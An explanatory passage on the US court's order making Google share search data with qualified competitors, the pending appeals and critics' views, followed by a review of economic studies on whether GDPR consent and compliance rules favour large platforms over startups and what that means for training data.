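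Google must also sell its search results to these competitors for five years. In the first year they can use them for up to 40 percent of their queries, and the limit falls after that. Google's usual ban on copying the results still applies, so a startup can use them to keep its users while it builds its own engine, but not as training data. The government had asked for prices at Google's marginal cost. Brave, which sells its own results, objected that this would ruin independent suppliers and encourage companies that just relabel Google's results. The judge agreed and chose ordinary commercial terms.

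The U.S. entry conditions look easier than Europe's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes a "Qualified Competitor" as one that meets privacy and security standards and has a plan to invest and compete in or with the search markets. AI companies can qualify. The definition sets no minimum number of users, though the standards could be expensive for a small startup to meet.

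Critics think the order is too weak. DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, said in 2025 that it wouldn't force the changes needed to address Google's illegal behaviour. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that two judges have found that Google broke the law but let it keep the tools it uses against competitors. The other judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined in September 2026 to make Google sell parts of its advertising business. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

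### Is the sharing on hold?

No court has paused the US order, but it isn't clear that any competitor has received data under it. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause on the data-sharing duties, while accepting other parts of the judgment for now. It said it could never recover its trade secrets if it shared them and then won the appeal, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). It also cited user privacy and possible harm to advertisers.

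On 7 May 2026, Mehta denied Google's request for a pause as premature. Licence terms, privacy safeguards and the list of recipients were "far from established", according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can request a pause again (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)). Google has complained that the government is demanding measures that go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

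The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeal in February, challenging the judge's refusal to ban Google from paying for default placement. They did not seek to revive the sale of Google's Chrome browser. A payment ban may matter more for training data than the data sharing does, because a company that wins a default gets new clicks every day, including clicks on local and recent searches, which shared datasets handle badly. The department points to Windows computers, where Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser. The trial court found that the extra searches had helped bring Bing's desktop quality nearly level with Google's.

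Google argues that it won through competition on the merits. It also says the court should have estimated how much ground rivals would have gained without the illegal contracts and restored only that. The contracts covered about half of all US searches, but many of those users would presumably have chosen Google anyway, so the contracts account for less than half of its click data, and the share is hard to estimate. The government replies that the law doesn't require such an estimate, because nobody can reconstruct a market that never existed. If the appeals court sides with Google on this point, the sharing order is at serious risk of being overturned. The court also has a brief from Allcott and Gentzkow, whose study predicted that access to Google's click data would barely change Bing's market share.

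Both sides in the Google search appeal asked the D.C. Circuit for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court had not scheduled one by 21 October, according to the government's brief of that date. The court usually takes about a year from the notice of appeal to a decision (Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026)). A hearing in December or later would make a decision in 2027 more likely.

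### Does privacy law favour large companies?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied to companies of nearly every size since May 2018. Many economists suspect that it protects the platforms from competition, for three reasons. Compliance has a large fixed cost. If a lawyer, a consent system and record-keeping cost €50,000 a year, that is €5 per user for an app with 10,000 users and a twentieth of a cent per user for one with 100 million. People may be more willing to click "agree" for a company they already know. A platform can learn a lot from its own services, whereas a startup that buys or pools data needs a legal basis for each exchange.

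*Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) models consent rules and finds that they can hurt small and new companies most, especially where services are free, because a startup can't cut its price to make up for the bother of another consent form.

The best-known evidence comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and when developers launch them, they calculated that the law would reduce total app use by about a third in the long run. They reasoned that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages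 launches also prevents some hits.

Some of those exits may have had other causes. Google was cleaning up its store at the time and said that in 2017 it had removed more than 700,000 apps for breaking its rules. Most apps in the store were also available in Europe, so it is hard to find a comparison group the law didn't affect. The fall in new apps is more worrying for startups than the exits, because many of the apps that left probably had few users.

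*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that EU technology startups got fewer venture deals than their American counterparts after the law took effect, and that the effect was stronger for young companies.

Evidence about concentration is more mixed. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites cut their use of suppliers by 15 percent and tended to keep the big ones, so concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained share. These changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers alone.

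There is also evidence that a smaller company can cope with less data. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) examines a company that predicts purchases for online travel sites. After the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers, but its predictions didn't get significantly worse. Before the law, privacy-conscious people had often deleted their cookies, so one person looked like several new visitors with short histories. Once those people could opt out, the remaining histories were longer and cleaner. Similarly, recommenders often benefit more from additional records per person than from additional people.

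Regulators have also used privacy law against the platforms. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice sharply limited Meta's grounds for combining data from other sites for personalised advertising without consent. That year Meta also received the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The DMA's extra consent rules bind only gatekeepers, so a startup that wants to combine data from two services has fewer rules to follow than Google.

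None of these studies measured the effect on model training. Requiring consent probably favours large platforms there, at least for tasks that need data from many people. If 5 percent of users let a company train on their records, a platform with 100 million users gets data from 5 million people, while a startup with 10,000 users gets data from 500.
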